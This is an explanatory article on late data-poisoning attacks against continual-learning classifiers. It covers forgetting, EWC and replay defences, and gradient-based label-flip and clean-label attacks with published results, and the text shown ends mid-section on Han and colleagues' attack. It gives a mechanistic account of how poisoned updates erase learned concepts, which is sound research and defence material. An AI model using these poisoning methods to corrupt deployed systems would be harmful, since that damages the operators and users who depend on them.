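# Data poisoning after a concept has been learned: late attacks on continual learning and anomaly filters against them

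## What does it mean to poison a model that keeps learning?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model trains on, so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Liu and Ditzler note in *PACOL* (2023) that early studies mostly dealt with models that train once, on a fixed dataset. But spam and malware change, so the operator of a spam filter or malware detector has to keep updating it with new examples. Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, and a poisoned update can also damage an ability that the model learned much earlier from good data.

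### Learning one task after another

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, usually without keeping the earlier ones. The alternative is to keep all the data and retrain from scratch whenever more arrives. Practitioners in industry tend to do this despite the computation it requires, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Continual learning is for cases where retraining takes too much computation, the model has to learn on a small device, or privacy rules forbid keeping old data.

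The standard toy problem is Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each. A model first learns to tell 0 from 1. It then loses access to those images and learns to tell 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The mapping it has learned from images of 0 and 1 to their correct labels is an example of a concept.

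Now suppose training is over and someone shows the model a 3. The right answer depends on the scenario, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three. In task-incremental learning, the model is told that the image belongs to the 2-and-3 task and only has to pick between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't given the task and doesn't need it, because it always has to decide whether the digit is even or odd. Only the kind of input changes from task to task, as when a self-driving car learns to drive in sunshine and later in snow. In class-incremental learning, the hardest of the three, the model isn't given the task and has to pick the digit out of all ten, even though 3s and 1s never appeared in the same training dataset.

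In task-incremental learning, the task is always known, so one can train a separate network for each task and avoid forgetting entirely. No later update, poisoned or clean, can then change the network that handles 0 and 1. Later updates can damage earlier learning only if old and new tasks share parameters.

Papers on poisoning don't always use these names precisely. For example, Liu and Ditzler use "task incremental" for a setting in which the model predicts classes without knowing the task, which is closer to class-incremental learning as defined above.

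### Forgetting, and a penalty against it

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of the model's error on the current training data. While the model trains on 2s and 3s, the loss doesn't include errors on 0s and 1s, so training changes parameters that mattered for 0 and 1 to fit 2 and 3. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

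In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the effect might be mild, since many small changes could mostly cancel out. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise. In a 2024 chapter that recounts this history, van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks well if the examples are mixed together, so the cause isn't a lack of room in the network.

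Freezing the parameters would stop the forgetting, but it would also stop the model from learning anything new. There is usually a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) shows both failures on a version of MNIST in which each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. Under ordinary training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. Tying every parameter equally firmly to its old value made the network remember the first task much better, but it could no longer learn the second one properly.

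Their remedy was to tie some parameters more firmly than others. The same idea runs through the whole family of regularisation-based methods, which train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(\mathcal{D}_{\tau}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\theta_i$ for a single one. $\mathcal{D}_{\tau}$ is the dataset of the current task, task $\tau$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(\mathcal{D}_{\tau})$ is the loss on it. $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of parameter $i$ when training on the previous task ended. $I_i$ is the parameter's importance, an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it. The sum runs over all parameters, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the whole penalty. A larger $\lambda$ favours stability over plasticity, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

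If $\lambda = 1$ and two parameters have importance 10 and 0.1, moving the first by 0.5 adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the total, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.025. Training will therefore mostly change the second parameter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the parameters that matter more. Neither term depends on whether the labels in $\mathcal{D}_{\tau}$ are true, so a mislabelled image affects the parameters like any other.

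The methods differ mainly in where the importance comes from. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, computes it at the end of each task from a quantity called the Fisher information:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)^{2}\right]$$

$F_i$ is the average, over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, of the squared rate at which the label's log-probability changes with parameter $i$. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced synaptic intelligence, which instead tracks during training how much each parameter's movement has lowered the loss. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) records the old model's outputs on the new images and penalises the updated model for departing from them. In the running example, the model retains what it learned about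 0 and 1 by keeping its old outputs steady on pictures of 2s and 3s.

EWC is old for this field but still current. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it, with the same importance formula, in its background on continual training for foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks).

### Replay

Replay, the other main protection, mixes examples of old tasks into the training data for the new one. Stored replay uses a small buffer of real old images. In generative replay, a second model learns to produce images that resemble the old ones, and the previous version of the classifier usually labels them. The next round of training then treats any wrong labels as correct.

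The balance between old and new data also matters. In the form of generative replay that Liu and Ditzler use, data from the current task, number $\tau$, have a weight of $1/\tau$ in the loss, and generated data have the rest. During the fifth task, new images get a fifth of the weight and replayed images get four fifths.

van de Ven and colleagues compared all these methods in 2022 on Split MNIST, with the digits paired at random. The table gives the percentage of test images that the model classifies correctly at the end of training, averaged over the five tasks.

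| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Stored replay, 100 examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

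The 19.9 at the top right is about what one would expect from a model that recognises only the last two digits, since they make up a fifth of the test. EWC barely improves on it. Van de Ven and colleagues' explanation is that a penalty can preserve the ability to tell 0 from 1 but, unlike replay, gives the model no chance to compare 1 with 2, because those two never appear together.

Generative replay looks best here partly because handwritten digits are easy to imitate. On Split CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in a hundred classes, it reached only 9.7% accuracy in the class-incremental scenario, compared with 37.6% for stored replay and 49.8% for training on everything at once.

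Even EWC's good task-incremental score depends on a well-chosen $\lambda$. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019, *Three scenarios for continual learning*) got competitive results where several other groups had not, and attributed this to trying a much wider range of values. The values they chose were several orders of magnitude larger than usual.

If a method forgets nearly everything even when trained on clean data, an attacker has hardly any learned concept left to destroy, so a low score after poisoning is weak evidence that the attack worked.

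### Measuring what a model has lost

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define it by testing the model on every task each time it finishes training on one. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks in all,

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

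Each term is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy right after the model learned it. A negative result means that later training hurt earlier tasks, and a positive result means that it helped. A large negative result is called catastrophic forgetting.

With two tasks, backward transfer has only one term. In an invented example, a model scores 0.99 on 0s and 1s after the first task and 0.93 after a clean second task, so backward transfer is 0.93 − 0.99 = −0.06. When the second task is rerun with some poison in its data, the score on 0s and 1s falls to 0.41 and backward transfer is −0.58. The poison accounts for only the 0.52 difference between the two runs, because the model would have forgotten a little anyway.

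How much a model forgets without an attack varies a great deal. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks, without any attacker, on twenty digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. A network with no protection against forgetting had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass through each task's data, and −0.40 after five passes. With EWC, backward transfer went from −0.19 to −0.11. With their method, which stores some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, it went from +0.05 to −0.02. So a backward transfer of −0.40 is not evidence of poisoning unless a clean run of the same model, with the same amount of training, does much better.

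The averaging can also hide an attack. Suppose there are five tasks, and an attacker lowers accuracy on the 0-and-1 task from 0.99 to 0.41 while the rest stay the same. Backward transfer averages four terms, three of them zero, so it comes out at about −0.15, which could be mistaken for ordinary forgetting. For an attack on one task, the accuracy on that task is more informative. Definitions of backward transfer also vary a little. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on continual learning for malware analysis, averages over the state of the model after every later task and not only after the last one, though the formulas agree when there are two tasks.

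### Kinds of poison

Poisoning happens during training, unlike evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input when the model is in use. This definition needs little change for today's large models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning with harmful fine-tuning as attacks that inject malicious samples into a training pipeline to make the model misbehave.

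Attackers poison models for different purposes. One may want general degradation, which leaves the model too inaccurate on everything to be usable. Another may want a targeted failure. In the wider literature this usually means that the model assigns certain chosen inputs to a particular wrong class, but in continual learning the target is often an entire earlier task. For example, a digit classifier might stop recognizing 0 and 1 while its accuracy on the other digits looks normal. A third may want a backdoor, a planted association that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A classifier with a backdoor might read every ordinary 0 correctly and fail only on 0s with a small white square in one corner. Backdoors combine elements of poisoning and evasion, because the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the later input.

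Poisoned samples also come in different forms. Label-flip poison consists of real samples with wrong labels, such as a picture of a 0 labeled as a 1. Anyone who looks at the picture and its label together can see the mistake. In clean-label poison, the labels are correct but the attacker has altered the inputs, often too slightly for a person to notice, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack.

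Finally, attackers differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters and how it trains. A black-box attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge; for example, they might know the training method and have similar data but not know the parameters. These labels describe only knowledge, and every poisoner also needs a way to get samples into the training data.

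### When the poison comes late

In late poisoning, the model first learns the target task well from clean data. The operator then discards that data or keeps only traces of it in a small replay buffer, a generator, or a list of importance values. Later, the attacker slips poisoned samples into the data for a later task, called the poisoned task. When the model trains on them, its accuracy on the target task drops.

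In the running example, the images of 0 and 1 were clean and correctly labeled. The poison is in the dataset for 2 and 3, or the one for 8 and 9. Liu and Ditzler stress that the attacker can pick any future task and never has to touch the data from which the model learned the target. Carefully checking the first dataset therefore doesn't protect the model against poison in the fifth.

Discarding the old data makes the damage hard to undo. An operator who still had the images of 0 and 1 could train on them again. Without them, the operator can only use anomaly filters to catch the poison before the model trains on it, or go back to a saved copy of the model and lose whatever it has learned since.

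### Hostile data in systems already in use

People usually cite Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours Tay was posting racist remarks. Microsoft took it offline, and Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published an apology. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

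Tay certainly received hostile input while it was live, but it is much less clear that this was poisoning. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and that some of the worst posts came about that way. Repeating a sentence on command isn't learning from it, and needn't change the bot's parameters. eWeek also describes Tay moving on from parroting to hostile posts of its own. That could reflect learning from the conversations, but the spokesperson referred to commenting and didn't mention training, so Tay is a weak example of poisoning. It is a weaker example of late poisoning, because there is no sign that it lost a concept it had earlier got right.

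*Attacks against machine learning* (2018), a survey of threats to classifiers by Google's Elie Bursztein, describes attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping the filter will learn from the reports. There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These attempts fit much of the definition. The filter could already tell spam from ordinary mail, and the hostile samples arrived afterwards, through a channel that feeds later training. They were simple label-flip poison, real messages with the wrong label, and the spammers needed only the button that every user has. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed the filter's behavior, or what Google does with old training data. If each new version of the filter trains on a large archive of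 earlier mail as well as on recent reports, the old examples would counteract the false ones, and the attempts would count as poisoning of a regularly updated system but not as late poisoning in the strict sense.

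## How do poisoned samples that arrive late erase something already learned?

Each training step adds up the influence of all the examples it uses, so whether false "not spam" reports damage a spam filter depends on the other examples in the training data.

### How hard one example pulls

At each step, training computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would change with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The gradient for a set of examples is the average of their individual gradients, so each example exerts its own pull. For a classifier, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write the gradient in essentially this form:

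$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\theta)\,(p_i-y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. For input $i$, $p_i$ lists the probabilities the model gives to the classes, and $y_i$ has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per class, and $J_i$ describes how the scores for input $i$ change with each parameter. The label affects the gradient only through $p_i-y_i$, so an example contributes more to the gradient the more its label disagrees with the model's output, whether or not the label is correct.

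Suppose a model that separates 0s from 1s gives an image of a 0 a 0.99 probability of being a 0. If the label is 0, $p-y$ is (−0.01, 0.01), and the image pushes the score for 0 up with strength 0.01. If an attacker has flipped the label to 1, $p-y$ is (0.99, −0.99), and the image pushes that score down with strength 0.99. $J$ is the same in both cases because the image is the same, so the flipped sample pushes every parameter in the opposite direction, 99 times as hard.

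The ratio grows as the model learns the concept better. At a probability of 0.999, the flipped sample's gradient is 999 times as large as the correct sample's. The poison also has to close a larger gap between the model's two scores before the model starts getting the image wrong. The gap is 6.9, compared with 4.6 at a probability of 0.99. But the poison's gradient shrinks slowly as the gap closes, and is still 0.5 when the model is undecided.

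### Why clean examples normally hold the balance

Now suppose the model trains on 99 correctly labelled images of 0 for every flipped one. At a probability of 0.99, the correct images pull with a total strength of 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, which exactly matches the flipped one. If the probability slips to 0.9, they pull with 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 against 0.9, and it goes back up. More generally, with $N$ correct samples and $k$ flipped ones, the pulls balance at

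$$p=\frac{N}{N+k}$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, the model settles at 0.95 and still classifies its 0s correctly.

This calculation treats all images of 0 as interchangeable, but real networks can tell them apart and, given time, memorise individual wrong labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and only later memorised the wrong labels. They proved that the same thing happens in a simple linear model. As the model fits the clean examples, their contribution to the gradient vanishes and the wrong labels come to dominate it. The clean examples therefore don't cancel the wrong labels permanently, but they remain in the training set and contribute to the gradient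 again as soon as the model starts to get them wrong.

Measurements on real networks show that clean and mislabelled examples push the weights in opposing directions. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) compares the average gradients of the two groups on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels, and the combined gradient was much smaller than either group's own.

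Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, measured how a network learns right and wrong labels at the start of training. They trained it on MNIST with 5% wrong labels, making one update per pass through the data. After the first pass, the network reproduced 10.9% of the wrong labels and only 2.9% of the right ones. After the second, it reproduced 46.3% of the right labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones. They attribute this to each mislabelled example getting a stronger individual push at first, which the regularities in the clean data soon outweigh. They expect the wrong labels' early advantage to shrink or disappear when training uses small batches, as it usually does.

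### What a later task takes away

Liu and Lu also approximate how much one small training step changes the loss on the clean examples. Let $g_c$ and $g_n$ be the gradients of the clean and mislabelled examples, and $\eta$ the size of the step. Then

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2+\langle g_c,g_n\rangle\right)$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The squared term comes from the clean examples and can only lower the clean loss. In joint training, this reduction usually outweighs the harm from the inner product.

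In late poisoning, the target task's examples are no longer in the training data. The same approximation then gives, for the loss on the old task,

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\left(\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{new}}\rangle+\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{poison}}\rangle\right)$$

The squared term is gone. The inner product with $g_{\text{new}}$ accounts for ordinary forgetting or, if it is positive, for a new task that helps an old one. The inner product with $g_{\text{poison}}$ captures the attack's effect. A 0 with a flipped label makes it strongly negative, so the loss on real 0s rises with every step. In the balance formula, $N$ is now zero, and the only resting point is $p=0$, where the model assigns all its probability to the wrong answer.

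Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, used a cruder poison to compare joint training with sequential training. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and blurred all the training images of one class in the third task. When the network trained on all the tasks at once, accuracy on the classes of the first two tasks was 93.4% without the blur and 93.8% with it. When it learned the tasks in sequence, using the learning without forgetting method, the blur reduced final accuracy on those classes from 62.3% to 43.8%. Pawlak and colleagues explain the difference as the gradient account does. In joint training the network sees clean examples of the other classes at the same time, but in a sequence it trains on the poisoned task alone. Their poison wasn't aimed at any earlier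 class, so a late update can evidently damage old concepts without containing old images.

### What is left to resist the poison

Once the clean examples are gone, only the protections against forgetting can counteract the poison. Regularisation-based methods use a spring-like penalty whose gradient for parameter $i$ is $2\lambda I_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$. The resulting pull towards the old value is zero when the new task begins and grows as the parameter moves away. Suppose the poison pulls steadily with strength 1 on two parameters, with $\lambda=1$ and importances of 10 and 0.1. The first settles 0.05 away from its old value and the second 5 away. The penalty limits how far the poison moves the model, but it doesn't bring the model back while the poison is still pulling, and more poison moves it further.

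EWC's importance values also shrink when the model is confident. For the image of a 0 with probability 0.99, the Fisher information with respect to the gap between the two scores is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an image on which the model is undecided. So EWC can end up protecting a well-learned concept only weakly, unless the operator compensates with a large $\lambda$.

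Raising $\lambda$, the weight of the protection, doesn't simply solve the problem either. When Pawlak and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, the poison's effect on earlier tasks more than doubled, from a relative drop of 3.1 to 7.1. Stronger protection had improved accuracy on those tasks, so there was more accuracy to lose. Learning without forgetting may have another weakness, because it checks the model's old outputs on the new images, which the attacker has altered.

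A regularisation penalty on change can't separate harmful change from useful change. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves a consequence of this. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts their data in a consistent direction, then for some problems no regularisation-based method can guarantee that the model's excess error shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. The poison looks statistically like a legitimate change of task, so a penalty strong enough to block it would also block real learning. The theorem covers overall error across a long sequence of tasks, not error on one chosen old task. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that every such method fails in practice.

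After the poisoned task ends, EWC measures importance again and ties the parameters to their current, damaged values, so the protection can then help the attacker. In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021), Umer and Polikar argue more generally, based on experiments with backdoors, that an attacker can exploit the mechanisms that retain old knowledge.

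### Getting the same pull from a correct label

Flipped samples are easy to notice because a picture of a 0 doesn't belong in a dataset of 8s and 9s, especially with the label 1. But the training update depends on the difference between the model's output and the label, $p-y$, and an attacker can also create this difference by changing the output. If the model classifies a slightly altered 8 as a 0, the correct label, 8, produces nearly the same $p-y$ as a real 0 mislabelled as an 8. Training on the altered image lowers the model's score for 0 on whatever features the image shares with real 0s.

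*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) tested a late poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, with one class per task. After the model learned a class from clean images, the attacker altered a little under half of the next class's images so that the model would mistake them for the earlier class. The attack worsened forgetting in over 60% of the tasks for iCaRL and ER-ACE, two continual-learning methods that replay stored examples. A third method, DER, adds a new part to the network for each task and freezes the older parts. It retained the earlier classes, which is consistent with the damage coming from overwritten shared parameters. The attack was easy to notice, however, because accuracy on the new class fell to nearly zero.

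A more precise version copies the whole gradient of a flipped sample. Li and Ditzler, in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022), proposed it and developed it further in *PACOL* the following year. (Liu and Ditzler are the same two people: the first page of *PACOL* prints Huayu Li's surname as Liu.) They start from a single training step on a new task that contains flipped samples of the old one:

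$$\theta_{\text{next}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{\text{new}};\theta),Y_{\text{new}}\big)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta),Y_{\text{flip}}\big)$$

Here $f(X;\theta)$ is the model's output on inputs $X$, and $Y$ stands for their labels. The last term, which Liu and Ditzler call the malicious gradient, does the damage. The attacker then looks for altered inputs $\tilde{X}_{\text{new}}$ from the new task, with their correct labels, that satisfy

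$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{X}_{\text{new}};\theta),Y_{\text{new}}\big)\approx\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta),Y_{\text{flip}}\big)$$

This works because samples influence the parameters only through their gradients. If the altered samples had the same gradient as the mislabelled old ones, a training step on either would produce the same parameters. The model would then lose as much of the old task, even though the altered data contained no old images or wrong labels. In the running example, a slightly altered 8, labelled 8, would have the same effect as a 0 labelled 1.

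The match is only approximate in practice, because the network that Liu and Ditzler used for rotated digits has nearly half a million parameters, while an image has only 784 pixels, each of which the attacker can change only slightly. An imperfect match that points in roughly the right direction still raises the old loss, but by less per step. The match also belongs to one setting of the parameters and degrades as training moves them. The derivation leaves out the regulariser and replay. Clean-label poison should therefore do the same kind of damage as flipped labels, but less of it.

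Gradient matching is older than these two papers. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2020) used it to poison ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so that networks trained on it from scratch would misclassify a chosen test image. That goal is narrower than making a model forget a whole task, but the result shows that gradient matching also works on larger images.

### How much damage Liu and Ditzler measured

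Liu and Ditzler trained models on sequences of five tasks, and their attack targeted the first task. The first three tasks were clean, and 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data for tasks 4 and 5 was poison. They tested three regularisation-based methods, EWC, synaptic intelligence and online EWC (which keeps one running set of importance values), on rotated digits, with all ten digits in every task. They tested generative replay on the rotated digits and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), each split into tasks of two classes.

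The table gives final accuracy on the first task, in percent. The clean-label column is for an attacker who knows the model's parameters.

| Method and data | No poison | 1% flipped | 3% flipped | 3% clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2 | 60.8 | 41.1 | 58.2 |
| Online EWC, rotated digits | 64.8 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence, rotated digits | 54.5 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
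| Generative replay, rotated digits | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 84.7 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 | 68.0 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 65.0 |
| Generative replay, split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 76.3 |

With 5% flipped labels, EWC's accuracy on the first task fell to 33.0%, 30 points lower than in the clean run. Its accuracy on the other four tasks ended between 5.6 points lower and 3.5 points higher than without poison, so most of the damage was to the task the attacker targeted. The regularisation experiments used 128 images per training step, so each step included about six poisoned images at 5% and about one at 1%. EWC seems to resist the lower dose much better, since at 1% it lost only 2.4 points, which is within the paper's error margins.

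Clean-label poison did less damage than flipped labels, as expected. At 5%, it lowered accuracy to 55.7% for EWC and to 83.4% for generative replay on rotated digits. Its largest effect was on split MNIST, where accuracy on the first task fell from 87.1% to 65.7%. For EWC at 1%, the effect was again too small to distinguish from chance. Although flipped labels did more damage, they were mostly easier to catch in the same paper's filter tests.

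The lowest score was 4.3%, for generative replay on split MNIST with 5% flipped labels. Guessing between two digits would score 50%, and guessing among all ten 10%, so the model was wrong about 0s and 1s more often than if it had only forgotten them and guessed. This fits the prediction that unopposed flipped samples keep shifting the model until it is confident of the wrong answer.

It's also possible that the old concept survives somewhere in the network. Liu and Lu trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with 80% of the labels wrong. The networks' answers were badly corrupted, but when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but fitting the wrong labels had hidden it. However, those networks saw correct examples of the rule throughout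 training, which a late-poisoned model does not. Liu and Ditzler also measured only their models' answers, so their results don't show whether the old concept survived inside.

### Why generative replay didn't protect

Liu and Ditzler found generative replay more vulnerable to poisoning than the regularisation-based methods, although they remark that replay should intuitively relieve it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the replay experiments used a different kind of network and started from a much higher accuracy. Still, at 1% flipped labels on rotated digits, generative replay ended up at 49.6% accuracy, below EWC's 60.8%.

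The balance formula makes this result even more surprising, because it predicts almost no drop in accuracy, while the model in the experiment lost nearly half its accuracy. During task 4, new data have a quarter of the weight in the loss, so 1% poison has a weight of 0.0025. Replayed data have the other three quarters. If the generated images are spread evenly over the three old tasks, the first task gets a weight of 0.25, a hundred times as much as the poison, and the model should settle at a probability of about 0.99.

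So the replayed examples can't have been acting like ordinary clean ones. Liu and Ditzler don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the poison consists of real images from the first task, while the replayed images are imitations. If a network can tell them apart, it can fit both by classifying generated 0s as 0 and real 0s as 1. It would then misclassify the test images, which are real. By the fifth task, the generator has also learned its 0s and 1s from the output of earlier generators, and each round of copying may take the images further from the originals.

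The labels on replayed images are a second weak point. If the previous version of the classifier assigns them, as is usual, the labels used during task 4 come from a classifier that hasn't trained on any poison, but those used during task 5 come from one that just has. Any errors it learned become training labels, so replay reinforces the damage instead of countering it. The generator also learns to imitate the poisoned images of 0 and 1 from task 4.

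Some evidence suggests that the generated images are to blame. Pawlak and colleagues gave their network a buffer of 2,000 real, clean samples and repeated the blurring attack on CIFAR-10. Final accuracy on the earlier classes was 73.9% without the poison and 73.8% with it. They warn that this result is too optimistic, because their set-up poisons only one task, which guarantees a clean buffer. The test also used blurred images, not flipped labels. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes a form of backdoor attack that relies on patterns generators reproduce badly. The model does well on the current task but forgets it later, when the replayed samples lack the pattern.

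One could test these explanations by showing the damaged model generated 0s. If it still classifies those correctly and fails only on real ones, the cause is the gap between real and generated images. If it fails on both, the labels are the more likely cause. Liu and Ditzler did not run this test or try a buffer of real images, so their results are evidence against generative replay as a defence, but not against replay in general.

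### What small image benchmarks can tell us

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, because the tasks have sharp boundaries and every poisoned run has a clean counterpart. Liu and Ditzler averaged their regularisation results over ten runs and reported accuracy for each task, so it's clear which concept was damaged. It is much less certain that the effects would be the same size in other settings.

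Poisoning did much less damage on CIFAR-10. With 3% flipped labels, generative replay lost 6.4 points there, compared with 78 on split MNIST, and 5% clean-label poison lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 75.6%. Liu and Ditzler don't say why. One plausible reason is that handwritten 0s look alike, so whatever a network learns from one flipped 0 applies to nearly all of them. Photographs of aeroplanes differ far more, and a network may be able to memorise the flipped ones individually without changing how it classifies the rest. The split SVHN results fit this explanation, since its images are photographs of digits and accuracy fell from 71.0% to 20.1%. However, the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments also differ in other ways, and two datasets are too few to settle the matter.

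Kluss and Bunzel ran 4,480 simulations in 2026, all on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest forgetting they report, about 25%, came from replacing all the images of one class with images of the next. The model forgot the class whose images were replaced, but it had never learned that class from clean data, so this isn't late poisoning in the strict sense. They leave attacks on small subsets of a task to future work.

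The split benchmarks also leave out the most natural source of resistance, new and correctly labelled samples of the old concept. Once a model has finished training on 0s and 1s, it sees correctly labelled examples of them again only through replay. A spam filter in daily use keeps receiving ordinary spam, most of it correctly reported. By the balance formula, if an update contained 5% correct samples of the old concept and 1% flipped ones, the model would settle at a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83, for the correct label and would still usually be right. Late poison should therefore be most dangerous for concepts that no longer appear in the incoming data, such as a malware family that nobody has seen for years.

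## How much does an attacker need to know or control?

To flip labels, an attacker needs only some images from the old task and a way to slip them into the training data of a later one. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Liu and Ditzler's clean-label poison also needs the model's gradients. In their experiments, using the gradients made the poison less conspicuous, but it did less damage than flipping labels.

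Other researchers assume different levels of access. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, assume the attacker has all the old data and the model. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, assume the attacker has the model but not the old data. Kang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the model, and Pawlak and colleagues assume the attacker has neither the model nor the old data. The attacker in Pawlak and colleagues' work blurs or otherwise corrupts the images of one task.

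NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by what the attacker can do as well as what they know. For late poisoning, the most important aspect of control is how much of the new data the attacker can alter.

| Attack | Old data needed | Model access needed | New data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | All earlier tasks | Parameters and training method | All |
| Liu and Ditzler, clean-label | Samples of the target task | Gradients | 1–5% |
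| Liu and Ditzler, flipped labels | Samples of the target task | None | 1–5% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | None | Parameters | All, in the main tests |
| Kang and colleagues | Each task's data as it arrives | None, but a good guess at the design | 10–40% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | None | None | Up to all |

In a similar comparison, Pawlak and colleagues count Kang and colleagues' attack as needing the data of a single task. That seems to understate the requirement, because Kang and colleagues' attacker trains private stand-ins for the operator's classifier and generator on every task in turn. To attack at the second task or later, the attacker must have followed the data from the start.

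An attacker doesn't even need old images to do harm. Kluss and Bunzel relabeled all the images of one class as a class that the model would learn later. This attack requires no knowledge of the model, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62%. But it isn't late poisoning, because the model hadn't learned the later class yet.

### With the old data and the model

Han and colleagues wanted to ruin performance on one chosen old task without harming performance on the other old tasks or the new one. Their attacker adds noise to every image in the new task and keeps the labels correct.

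The attacker trains a separate network to produce the noise. A copy of the model learns from the noisy images under the same penalty against forgetting that the operator uses. The attacker then tests the copy on the target task and adjusts the noise to make it do worse. Unlike gradient matching, this method accounts for how the model changes during training.

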